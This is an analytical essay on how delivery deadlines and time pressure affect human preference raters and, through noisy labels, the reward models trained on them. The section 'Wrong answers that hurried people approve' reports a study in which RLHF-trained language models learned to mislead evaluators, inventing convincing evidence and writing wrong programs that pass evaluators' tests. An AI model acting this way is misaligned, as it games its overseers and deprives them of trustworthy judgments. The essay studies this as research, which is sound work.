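A weekly delivery date does not fix how long a rater spends on each pair of answers, because a buyer who wants the batch sooner can either hire more raters or make the same raters work faster. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take about 1,160 hours, which 30 people can do in a full-time week and 120 people can do in ten hours each. Nearly all the experiments concern raters working faster on each item. There is little evidence on the effects of the delivery date itself besides raters' own accounts.

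### How long raters take

Raters often choose quickly even when nobody is hurrying them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, versus 4.73 minutes for scoring an output against a list of criteria. Annotators who compared two outputs of deliberately different quality chose the better one 66.9% of the time, which was more reliable than scoring against the criteria. However, the researchers estimated that about 66% of this advantage over chance, or about 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%, was associated with length. Good answers may need to be longer, so this doesn't prove that annotators were using length as a shortcut, but a rater who mostly picked the longer text would have looked fairly competent.

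The same task can also take different people very different amounts of time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each judged 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. Reading 900 words in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words a minute, roughly twice the usual adult speed, and leaves no time for the ratings. The researchers kept the fastest rater's data because this person was a professional reader with a steady pace. A steady pace makes it unlikely that the rater got tired and began to rush, but someone who skimmed from the start would also keep a steady pace. The researchers acknowledge that careless labels may have contributed to the group's low agreement.

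Records of time spent can identify raters worth checking, but they seldom settle whether those raters' judgments are reliable. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that annotators choosing between pieces of music listened to a median of 13.5 seconds of each, and considers this long enough for a meaningful choice. That is plausible for a piece that is plainly out of tune, but less so for one that deteriorates after a minute.

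### Limits on the time per item

In one set of experiments, time limits seemed to improve judgments. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, paid workers on the website CrowdFlower to judge how relevant news articles were to a search request. Workers did best with 25–30 seconds per article. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, contains the full results, which suggest that much of the improvement came from slowing people down.

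With no time limit, half the workers took less than about 13 seconds per article. In a later experiment, the article disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds, but workers could answer sooner. In the last experiment, workers saw the article for a set time and could not answer until that time was up. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the workers' majority choice and the trained assessors' labels, on the same five search topics throughout.

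| Time per article | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 25 seconds | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A maximum time barely changed the results, probably because most people were already finishing sooner. The clearest gain came from requiring US workers to spend exactly 30 seconds, more than twice as long as the typical worker had chosen. The rule gave most workers more time and stopped very slow ones from letting their attention drift, and both effects may have helped. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the US figure was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25 and 0.61 at 30.

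Very short limits lowered agreement. In another experiment with different articles, US workers' kappa was 0.52 with 15 seconds, 0.51 with 7 and 0.39 with 3. Indian workers' kappa fell from 0.43 with 15 seconds to about 0.35 with 7 or 3. All workers started with the longest limits, so they had practised on six articles before reaching the 3-second ones. Without that practice, the results would probably have been worse.

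Maddalena also divided 150 seconds of work on each article among different numbers of people. Twenty-five US workers with 6 seconds each reached a kappa of 0.54, and three with 50 seconds each reached 0.48. Among Indian workers, the group of twenty-five reached 0.38 and the group of three reached 0.49. Many hurried votes can sometimes replace a few slow ones, but preference labels usually come from one rater per pair, so there are no other votes to correct a mistake.

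Results from judging news articles apply only loosely to judging chat answers. Workers did worst on two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and Maddalena suggests that time limits suit general topics better. But laboratories tend to move toward harder prompts and more closely matched pairs of answers from round to round.

### Fast clicks and strong preferences

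A quick choice can also mean that one answer was obviously better. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to learn more from each choice, with a model that psychologists call a diffusion model. In it, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount, $a$. If $v$ is the strength of the true preference, then

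$$P(\text{picks the better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

Stronger preferences produce faster and more reliable choices. The choice probability has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rule, with a score difference of $2av$.

Time pressure can be represented as a lower $a$, because the rater settles for less evidence. The table halves it from 1 to 0.5.

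| Pair | Unhurried rater picks the better answer | Hurried rater picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ($v = 3$) | 99.8% | 95% |
| Moderate ($v = 0.8$) | 83% | 69% |
| Near-tie ($v = 0.1$) | 55% | 52% |

Hurrying reduces accuracy most on moderate pairs. Raters' choices on near-ties are almost random even without time pressure, and the better answer in a clear pair is easy to spot quickly. Test questions tend to be clear pairs, so the hurried rater would get 95% of them right and have a more than 90% chance of passing a ten-question test that requires nine correct answers. But the same rater would be wrong on nearly a third of the moderate pairs, which make up much of what a reward model can still learn from.

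The model covers only the decision, but raters spend most of their time reading when answers are long. It also assumes that a hurried rater weighs the same kind of evidence, but less of it. A rater who reads only the opening paragraphs, or looks only at the length, would make systematic errors that the model leaves out.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to estimate how strongly annotators preferred an answer when training reward models. If some annotators are always fast and careless, the method could wrongly treat their labels as strong preferences. To guard against this, it compares times within groups of pairs from the same annotator and of similar length. The results suggest that the method would have worked about as well without this grouping, so careless speed was probably not a large problem in that dataset. The risk would be greater in a weekly batch where one supplier is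 behind schedule.

### Wrong answers that hurried people approve

The most worrying experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), kept the time limit for each task fixed and compared how people judged answers from small language models before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two options correctly answered a question about a long text, after seeing a model's choice and its argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

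Training barely improved the models' accuracy but increased people's approval of their output by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows the share of decisions that were wrong and the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Task, and source of the training reward | Wrong decisions, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, judgments of earlier answers to such questions | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
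| Text questions, general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the text questions both times, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models had become better at producing answers that look right in a short check. They invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

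The three-minute limit on the text questions was very tight. The average text was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so reading all of it in time would take 1,250 words a minute. Someone with so little time has to search for a few key phrases, and will often accept an argument that quotes suitable ones. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so patient readers could usually work out the answer.

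Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their results don't show how many mistakes were due to haste. More time for raters might not have prevented the problem. In the first row of the table, the reward model learned from people with no time limit, yet approvals of wrong answers still rose by 24 points, about the same as with general chat preferences. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, wrong answers misled people far less often. The models were small by today's standards, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The results suggest caution about basing preference labels on short checks of long answers, especially after the policy has trained for several rounds on what such checks miss.

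### Long sessions and later batches

People also make more mistakes when they have been working too long, although evidence from preference labelling is thin. In interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators who compared long answers to programming requests called the task exhausting, and several admitted skimming and using rules of thumb. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94% of comparisons for the original prompts but only 40% for versions tailored to particular users, which tended to be longer. The 40% figure comes from very few comparisons, so its margin of error is huge. For the tailored versions, annotators also had to judge on behalf of someone unlike themselves, which may have lowered agreement.

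*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record over several batches, though for a different task. Three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches of 500. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The median time per tweet also fell, from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch.

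The students' faster pace does not seem to explain the fall in agreement. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. The largest fall in agreement, between the fourth and fifth batches, came after their speed had levelled off. Tweets on which all three agreed took about as long to label as tweets on which they disagreed.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found a stronger link between agreement and how close together in time the students labelled. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within one minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students took a month to label the last batch. The researchers suggest that academic pressure led the students to spread out the work.

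The figure of 0.98 is suspiciously high, given that the students often found it hard to separate negative tweets from neutral ones. The labelling website hid the students' answers from one another, but students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together. If they discussed their answers, agreement in the early batches was inflated and the real decline was smaller. Either way, the slowest delivery had the lowest agreement, so a generous deadline does not guarantee careful work.

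Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which may mean they were labelling without paying attention. Checking for long runs would be easy to adapt for preference labels. If the website shuffles the two answers, a rater who reads them should choose the same side ten or more times in a row only about once in every thousand comparisons.

Researchers often set rest periods without measuring their effect. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), annotators labelled Bengali internet memes in blocks of 45–50 minutes with compulsory breaks, and stopped after about 40–50 memes a day because they had reported losing concentration beyond that. No group worked without the cap for comparison. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes annotators' tiredness in a simulation, but the researchers assumed a figure for its effect because they found no measurements for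 particular labelling tasks.

### What raters report

Raters describe a connection between business deadlines and time per task, which the experiments leave out. AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers rated search results, checked chatbots' answers, moderated content and did similar jobs for 28 suppliers.

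Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these (at least 55 people, or about a third of the whole sample) said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short. This can affect labels even if everyone who skips is conscientious, because long and difficult items will end up with the people most willing to rush them.

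Some workers lost pay when they exceeded the time limit. One rater for the supplier Telus described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and said that someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Rules like these undo the main benefit of paying by the hour.

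One worker recalled the manager of Google's rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the supplier had not yet secured the project. A supplier that is late with a weekly batch also has a reason to shorten its time targets, although the survey did not cover delivery dates.

Workers also reported problems with training and instructions. Only 14% found the standards they had to meet completely clear, and 36% found them very unclear. Training was ineffective for 36%, and 26% were not paid for it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's headline figure is that 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. This includes everyone except the 13% who answered "never", even people who had the problem about once a month, while 46% had it several times a week or more. One fact checker described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession.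 A team on a weekly cycle may find such rapid changes hard to avoid.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised answers to someone with more expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to judge the parts they understood. This gets more items finished on time. But raters who cannot judge whether a drug dose is right will compare the tone and layout of two medical answers instead, so their errors will lean the same way, like the preference for copied sentences in 2019.

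A short delivery date also encourages suppliers to hire new people. The surveyed workers had been with their current employer for a median of one year. A WIRED report excerpted on Slashdot, a technology news site, describes GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, looking for ways to remove existing staff while hiring others. New raters can overcome some of their inexperience quickly. In Maddalena's experiment without time limits, US workers had an average kappa of about 0.39 on their first two articles and 0.54 on the next six, although Indian workers showed no such gap. Learning what a laboratory means by a better answer takes much longer, as the two months of rejected and improving batches in Beijing showed. A supplier that doubles its staff to meet one week's date will have beginners label much of that batch.

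The survey cannot show how common these practices are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which both campaign for better conditions, posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Nobody measured the accuracy of the workers' labels. The accounts are good evidence that timers and unpaid overruns exist, because workers at different suppliers independently described them in similar detail. A laboratory could check its own records for the effects of time limits. If many labels arrive just before the paid time runs out, and those labels agree less with careful relabelling than other labels on items of similar length, the limit is probably too short.

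### Ratings made with AI

A rater who is short of time can also ask a chat model to do the work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They read a real user's conversation, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of answers. A chat model can do each of these steps in seconds.

A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some contractors were doing this. Three people working on OpenAI projects told 404 Media that the rules forbid it, and two said that people had lost their jobs over it. Mercor, a company that employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. This contractor described needing "a little boost"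 and finding no joy in the work, and did not mention a deadline. Time pressure is a plausible motive, but Cox's reporting doesn't establish it.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many preference labels come from AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites a range of 33–46% for summarising, and adds that nearly half of workers continued covertly when asked to stop. These figures are about writing, where pasting in a model's text saves a lot of effort. Raters may use AI less to choose between two short answers, which takes little effort, but comparing two long technical answers takes more.

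Reviewers at OpenAI's suppliers look for signs that a rater used AI, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-text detectors as unreliable and tell reviewers not to reveal which signs made them suspicious. Most of these signs appear in the written critique. A choice between the left and right answers contains no wording to check, and a rater can hide fast work by waiting before submitting. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for such multiple-choice work that measures how well workers' answers predict one another after allowing for what an AI would have answered.

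Raters who copy the same chat model score better on ordinary agreement checks. In the earlier example, raters are right 83% of the time and agree on 72% of pairs. If a third of them copy the choices of one chat model that is also right 83% of the time, overall agreement rises to 75%, because two copiers always agree. If half of them copy, it rises to 79%. The labels are no more accurate than before, and the copiers' mistakes now fall on the same pairs.

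The other checks are little better at catching raters who copy a model's answers. These raters will usually give the same answer to a repeated item and will pass most clear-cut test questions. Current models may well answer questions of fact more accurately than a rater who has only five minutes, so some copied labels will be better than the rater's own. But the laboratory is paying human raters for judgments it could have got from the model for much less, and any bias in the model's choices will look in the data like the opinion of many people.

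Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random, or deliberately chose the worst. Test questions and repeated items would expose random choices fairly quickly. To detect copying from chat models, a team needs test questions that popular models get wrong and a careful person gets right, and it has to replace them as the models improve.

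## What theory says about noisy labels and reward models

A hurried rater produces more labels in a day and gets more of them wrong. Whether the extra labels make up for the extra mistakes depends on how wrong labels affect the reward model. If the mistakes are random, basic probability gives a fairly exact answer.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $q$, and that a slip reverses each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. The label then favours A if the rater would have chosen A and didn't slip, or would have chosen B and did:

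$$\tilde q = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model of errors to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. If 90% of careful raters would prefer A and slips reverse 20% of labels, 74% of the labels will favour A. As long as slips reverse fewer than half the labels, the better answer keeps its majority and therefore its higher score, but the gap between the scores shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap in this example falls from 2.20 at 90% to 1.05 at 74%.

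The table shows what happens to other pairs when $e$ is 20%.

| Careful raters who prefer the better answer | Labels that favour it | True gap | Gap implied by the labels | Share of the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

If every gap shrank by the same factor, a team could compensate by lowering the penalty for straying from the starting model. But large gaps shrink much more than small ones, and with this error rate no gap can exceed 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. A serious fault that lowers an answer's score by 4.60 points on the true scale lowers it by only 1.35 on the noisy one. Twelve small improvements in style that each add 0.12 on the noisy scale would then outweigh the fault, though they add only 2.4 in total on the true scale.

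This compression is strongest for mistakes such as misclicks, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. Errors from a tired rater who still notices serious faults would shrink the large gaps less.

Uneven shrinking can put answers in the wrong order if raters never compared them directly. Suppose three successive policies produce answers with true scores of 0, 2.2 and 4.4, and raters compare each answer with the one before. A fourth answer, with a true score of 5.0, is compared only with the first. If 20% of labels are reversed, each gap of 2.2 shrinks to 1.05, so the third answer scores 2.1 points above the first, while the fourth scores only 1.4 points above it. The best answer therefore scores below the second best. Comparing those two directly would reveal the mistake, which is a reason to include some pairs that skip over a round.

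*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can be useful even if the gaps between its scores are the wrong size. If it ranks all answers correctly, the policy that best balances its scores against the penalty will be better on average than the starting model. The guarantee is modest because it doesn't cover the size of the improvement.

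When the error rate is above 50%, a model trained on the labels learns the reverse of what raters prefer. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that, in the setting it analyses, the expected errors at flip rates equally far above and below 50% add up to one, so the expected error at 70% is one minus the expected error at 30%. At exactly 50%, training does no better than chance.

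### How much a noisy label is worth

Random errors average out, but a team needs more labels to average them. For a near-tie, slips shrink the effect of a real difference in quality by a factor of $1-2e$, while each label remains about as unpredictable as a coin flip. The number of labels needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a label with error rate $e$ carries

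$$(1-2e)^2$$

times the information of a clean one.

| Labels reversed by slips | Information per label | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.64 | about 1,560 |
| 20% | 0.36 | about 2,780 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25,000 |

Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same factor by another route. They prove that their corrected version of DPO falls short of the best possible policy by at most an amount of the order

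$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $d$ the number of adjustable parameters. To keep this limit fixed as errors increase, $n$ has to grow by $1/(1-2e)^2$. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy and assumes that the team knows the flip rate.

By the formula, a comparison from a careful rater with 10% errors is worth 0.64 clean labels, and one from a hurried rater with 20% errors is worth 0.36. Hurrying therefore yields more information per hour only if it makes the rater more than about 1.8 times faster. If the careful rater takes three minutes per pair, the hurried one has to take less than about one minute and 40 seconds.

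Even that comparison favors the hurried rater. On clear pairs, which 90% of careful raters would judge the same way, the same calculation gives a break-even of about 2.3. The buyer also has to check 1.8 times as many labels to re-examine the same share of them. In the diffusion model described earlier, halving the evidence that a rater gathers about a near-tie cuts both the decision time and the information to a quarter, so hurried and slow decisions yield the same information per second. Once reading time is included, the hurried rater is less efficient on near-ties too. The formula doesn't cover the systematic errors of raters who save time by reading less.

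### One label on many pairs, or several on fewer

A team can also spend its budget on collecting several labels for the same item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when this is worthwhile for ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a mushroom is poisonous. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. The benefit is greatest at middling accuracy, because perfect labellers make no mistakes to correct and a majority vote among labellers who guess at random is still right only half the time.

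They then simulated labelling errors in twelve datasets and trained decision trees on the results. On the mushroom data, with 60% accurate labels and 100 starting examples, buying more labels for the same examples improved the trees more than buying new examples did. With 80% accurate labels and 50 starting examples, buying new examples worked better. Both comparisons treated a new unlabelled example as free. When an example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were 60% accurate, five labels per example worked better than one on eleven of the datasets and equally well on the twelfth.

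The information formula is less favourable to labelling the same pair repeatedly. Suppose three raters each start from the same clean choice and record it wrongly 20% of the time. Their majority is wrong about 10% of the time and carries as much information as 0.63 clean labels. If they labelled three different pairs instead, their labels would carry as much as 1.08 clean labels. Single labels carry more information at every error rate in this calculation, because taking a majority discards some of the information in the votes. But the calculation assumes a model that averages smoothly over many similar examples, and decision trees trained on very noisy labels gained little from more of them. Reward models probably fall somewhere between the two.

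Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, derive an error bound for their own training method that favours one label per example if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. This assumes that the number of labels is fixed and extra examples cost nothing. In their image-recognition experiments, single labels also gave better results when workers were much less accurate, including with labels from real workers. Stiennon and colleagues' raters, whose implied accuracy is 83%, would just meet the threshold.

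Labeling a new pair usually takes little more time than relabeling an old one, because the policy can generate answers in seconds and a rater has to read the pair in full either way. Collecting one label per pair is therefore a sensible default. Anthropic's project may be an exception, because its raters also wrote the conversations. When writing takes most of the time, getting a second label on an existing conversation is much faster than collecting a new conversation.

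How the team uses repeated labels matters as much as how many it buys. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares a model trained on every individual vote with one trained on the majority choice. With $m$ votes per item, the variance of the model's estimates falls in proportion to $1/m$ when it is trained on every vote, but only $1/\sqrt m$ when it is trained on the majority choice. Going from one vote to nine divides the variance by nine in the first case and by roughly three in the second.

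A majority label hides how close the vote was. If 75% of people prefer an answer, a majority of nine raters will choose it 95% of the time, and if 90% prefer it, more than 99.9% of the time. The two pairs look almost the same after a majority vote, while the vote counts, typically 7–2 and 8–1, would give some sign of the difference. Majority labels also stretch the scores by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of raters. When 60% of people prefer an answer, the correct score gap is 0.41, but a majority of nine prefers it 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.01. Random slips shrink gaps instead, so a pool that mixes the two kinds of label will have no consistent scale.

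Training on every vote works best when the assumed formula for how raters choose is right. If the formula is wrong, for instance because some raters are much more erratic than others, a model trained on individual votes improves little further as $m$ grows, while one trained on majority votes keeps improving slowly. Cheng and colleagues assume throughout that all raters apply the same underlying standard and differ only in how reliably they apply it, so their case for majority voting does not extend to raters who want different things.

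When the formula is right, the precision of a model trained on individual votes depends only on the total number of votes, so in theory 1,000 pairs with three votes each are as useful as 3,000 pairs with one. A real reward model has to cover many kinds of prompt, so the 3,000 pairs would probably produce a better model. But a team loses little by repeating a small share of its items to measure agreement, as several of the projects described earlier did.

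Measuring every pair precisely would take too many labels. When between 30% and 70% of people prefer one answer in a pair, estimating that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 labels, as Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They conclude that teams should select pairs with large score gaps instead, and report that doing so produced better chat models.

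This selection may not suit later rounds. Lin and colleagues' argument concerns how closely the training loss from one label matches the loss from many, not how much a model can learn from a pair. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, nearly all the information comes from pairs on which people are fairly evenly split. Lin and colleagues also measure the gaps with a reward model trained on the same noisy labels, so the selection will keep any mistake that model is confident about.

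*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) similarly recommends setting aside the few most ambiguous items when money is short. That makes sense for producing accurate labels, but less so for training a reward model, which can learn from divided votes.

Teams that do want majority labels can collect fewer votes by stopping once the result is settled. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a policy for deciding, just before each planned repeat, whether to collect it. In the simplest case, the third vote is skipped when the first two agree, because it can't change the majority. Raters who agree 72% of the time would need an average of 2.28 votes per pair instead of three, or 24% fewer. However, the third vote has to wait for the first two, which lengthens the round.

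### Errors that do not average out

All of these calculations rely on mistakes that fall evenly in both directions. A shared shortcut doesn't. Suppose that on 20% of comparisons, chosen at random, raters skip the reading and pick the longer answer. If careful raters would prefer the longer answer with probability $q$, the labels favour it with probability

$$0.8\,q + 0.2$$

If raters pick the longer answer on 20% of comparisons regardless of quality and judge the rest carefully, the longer of two equally good answers gets 60% of the labels, and the reward model learns a bonus of 0.41 for length. If 60% of careful raters would prefer the shorter answer, 52% of the labels will still favour the longer one, so the labels rank the two answers in the wrong order. If raters instead clicked at random on those 20% of comparisons, the equally good answers would stay at 50% and the shorter answer would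 keep its lead.

More labels reduce random error but not the bias from the shortcut. The random error in an estimated preference falls from about ten percentage points after 25 labels to half a point after 10,000, but the shortcut still adds ten points to an evenly matched pair. With more labels, the reward model's estimate therefore gets closer to the wrong value.

The reward model learns the shortcut because training rewards it for predicting labels. The text of the answers contains no clue to a random slip, so the most accurate prediction is simply a less confident one. Length, by contrast, is easy to read off the text, and a model that gives longer answers higher scores predicts these labels better than one that doesn't. Nothing in the data marks the length bonus as a mistake. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, express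 this as a formula for ratings of single answers. If the label on an item is wrong with probability $\rho$, the expected training loss is

$$(1-\rho)\times\text{loss on the true label} + \rho\times\text{loss on the wrong labels}$$

Ordinary training therefore has to fit the wrong labels to reduce the loss, and it fits them most strongly on the items people most often get wrong.

Error rates that vary between items also distort the scores. If errors flip 5% of labels on short pairs and 35% on long ones, a 90% preference becomes 86% on the short pairs and 62% on the long ones. The implied score gap is then 1.8 for short pairs and 0.5 for long ones, so the reward model learns that quality matters much less in long answers. The error rate may exceed one half on a few items, such as those where a false claim sounds right to most people who don't look it up. Most labels on those items go to the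 false answer, and a larger batch makes the resulting error in the scores worse.

Showing answers in random order turns position bias into random error. If a rater clicks the left-hand answer without reading on 20% of items, and the website shuffles the answers, the better one is on the left half the time, so the effect is the same as a flip rate of 10%. Shuffling can't remove a preference for a particular style, because the style moves with the answer. Nishimori and colleagues argue that their method also handles one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always favours one company's stronger model over its weaker one. But their proof requires an error rate below 50% in each direction, and this annotator is wrong every time the weaker model gives the better answer.

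Raters with different standards produce another misleading average. Suppose 60% of raters want detail and choose the detailed answer 95% of the time, while the other 40% want brevity and choose it only 5% of the time. The detailed answer gets 59% of the labels, as it would from a group with a mild shared preference for detail. If a supplier's new recruits reverse the proportions the following week, it gets 41%. The reward model is trained on an apparent change in preferences, although no rater has changed their mind.

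### Recovering the true preferences

If every label has the same known chance of being reversed, a team can correct for it exactly, on average. Chowdhury and colleagues' method replaces the usual loss for a label with

$$\frac{(1-e)\times\text{loss for the label} - e\times\text{loss for the opposite label}}{1-2e}$$

With a label error rate $e$ of 20%, each label counts 1.33 times and the opposite label counts minus 0.33 times. This weighting cancels the errors in expectation and restores the gaps to their true size. It doesn't recover the lost information, so the team still needs about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors to get the same precision on near-ties.

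Correcting for the wrong flip rate can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the team assumes 20%. If 90% of careful raters would prefer the same response in a pair, 82% of the collected labels will favor it, and the correction will turn that into a preference of 103%. No finite reward gap can match a preference above 100%, so training will keep widening the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which compares the results of several values on held-out data.

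Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, which work without knowing the flip rate $e$. In these losses, the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite add up to a constant. Random flips then multiply the differences in expected loss between reward models by $1-2e$ without changing which model is best. The guarantee covers the order of the answers but not the size of the reward gaps between them, so a team that also needs accurate gaps must use another method.

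Label errors are much harder to correct when their rate depends on the item, because the same labels can have several explanations. If 59% of labels favour an answer, it may be that 59% of people prefer it and every label is correct. It could also be that 72.5% prefer it and 30% of labels are reversed, or that 95% prefer it and 40% are reversed. Any theoretical guarantee of recovering the true preferences has to rule out most of these possibilities by assumption.

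Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that the chance that a label is flipped follows a simple formula based on the answers' length, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and how far apart their scores are. They alternate between training the flip formula and training the policy. One theorem shows that, with unlimited data, the method finds the same best model as clean labels would if the flip formula is right. Another shows that training quickly finds the right flip formula if the model of preferences is already right and the features vary enough to tell their effects apart. Each theorem therefore assumes what the other concludes, and neither shows that training the two together from noisy labels will reach the right answer.

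The risk is greatest when the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, because the method then trains on the opposite of what the rater chose. This corrects the label if the estimate is right, but reverses a real preference if the rater belonged to a minority who like short answers.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of clean labels because noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to identify error rates that vary from item to item. It adjusts its estimates of these rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar items. Its proofs assume that, for every item, the chance of marking a good answer as bad and the chance of marking a bad one as good add up to less than one, and that the clean data is rich enough to single out one set of rates. The proofs cover yes-or-no ratings of single answers, and the paper leaves comparisons of pairs to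 future work.

Their experiments set aside 5% of the training data as clean. Producing clean labels for 5% of Meta's last weekly batch would take at least half the 830 hours estimated earlier for re-checking 10% of it, which is a lot of work but conceivable. If the laboratory's own researchers supply these labels, the method will also pull the reward model toward the researchers' tastes wherever they differ from the raters'.

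Other methods discard suspicious labels instead of correcting them. The optimal-transport method for single ratings, from the same group as *CleanRM*, leaves out labels that contradict those on similar answers. Its guarantee assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, and includes an error term for noise that remains in the labels it keeps. This should work well against stray clicks. It would miss a shortcut that most raters share, because the labels on similar answers would all contain the same mistake, and it would treat the labels of a careful rater who disagreed as noise.

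### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Errors also affect the test that teams most often use to judge a reward model, which is how often it predicts labels held out from training. If the model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, and slips reverse the held-out labels at rate $e$ regardless of whether the model is right, then by the same reasoning as for agreement between two raters, the measured accuracy is

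$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% if 20% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect model would score 80%.

A batch with more label errors can therefore make an unchanged reward model look worse. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% from one week to the next, the measured accuracy of the same 90% model falls from 82% to 74%. Closer pairs probably explain much of the fall from 74% to 67% described earlier for Anthropic's reward model, but a reward model with a constant 90% accuracy would show the same fall if label errors rose from 20% to about 29%.

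Label noise also makes real improvements harder to detect. If 20% of labels are wrong, a rise in true accuracy from 85% to 90% raises measured accuracy only from 71% to 74%. Meta set aside 1,000 test comparisons from each batch. With that many comparisons, each measurement has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so a team could easily miss the gain.

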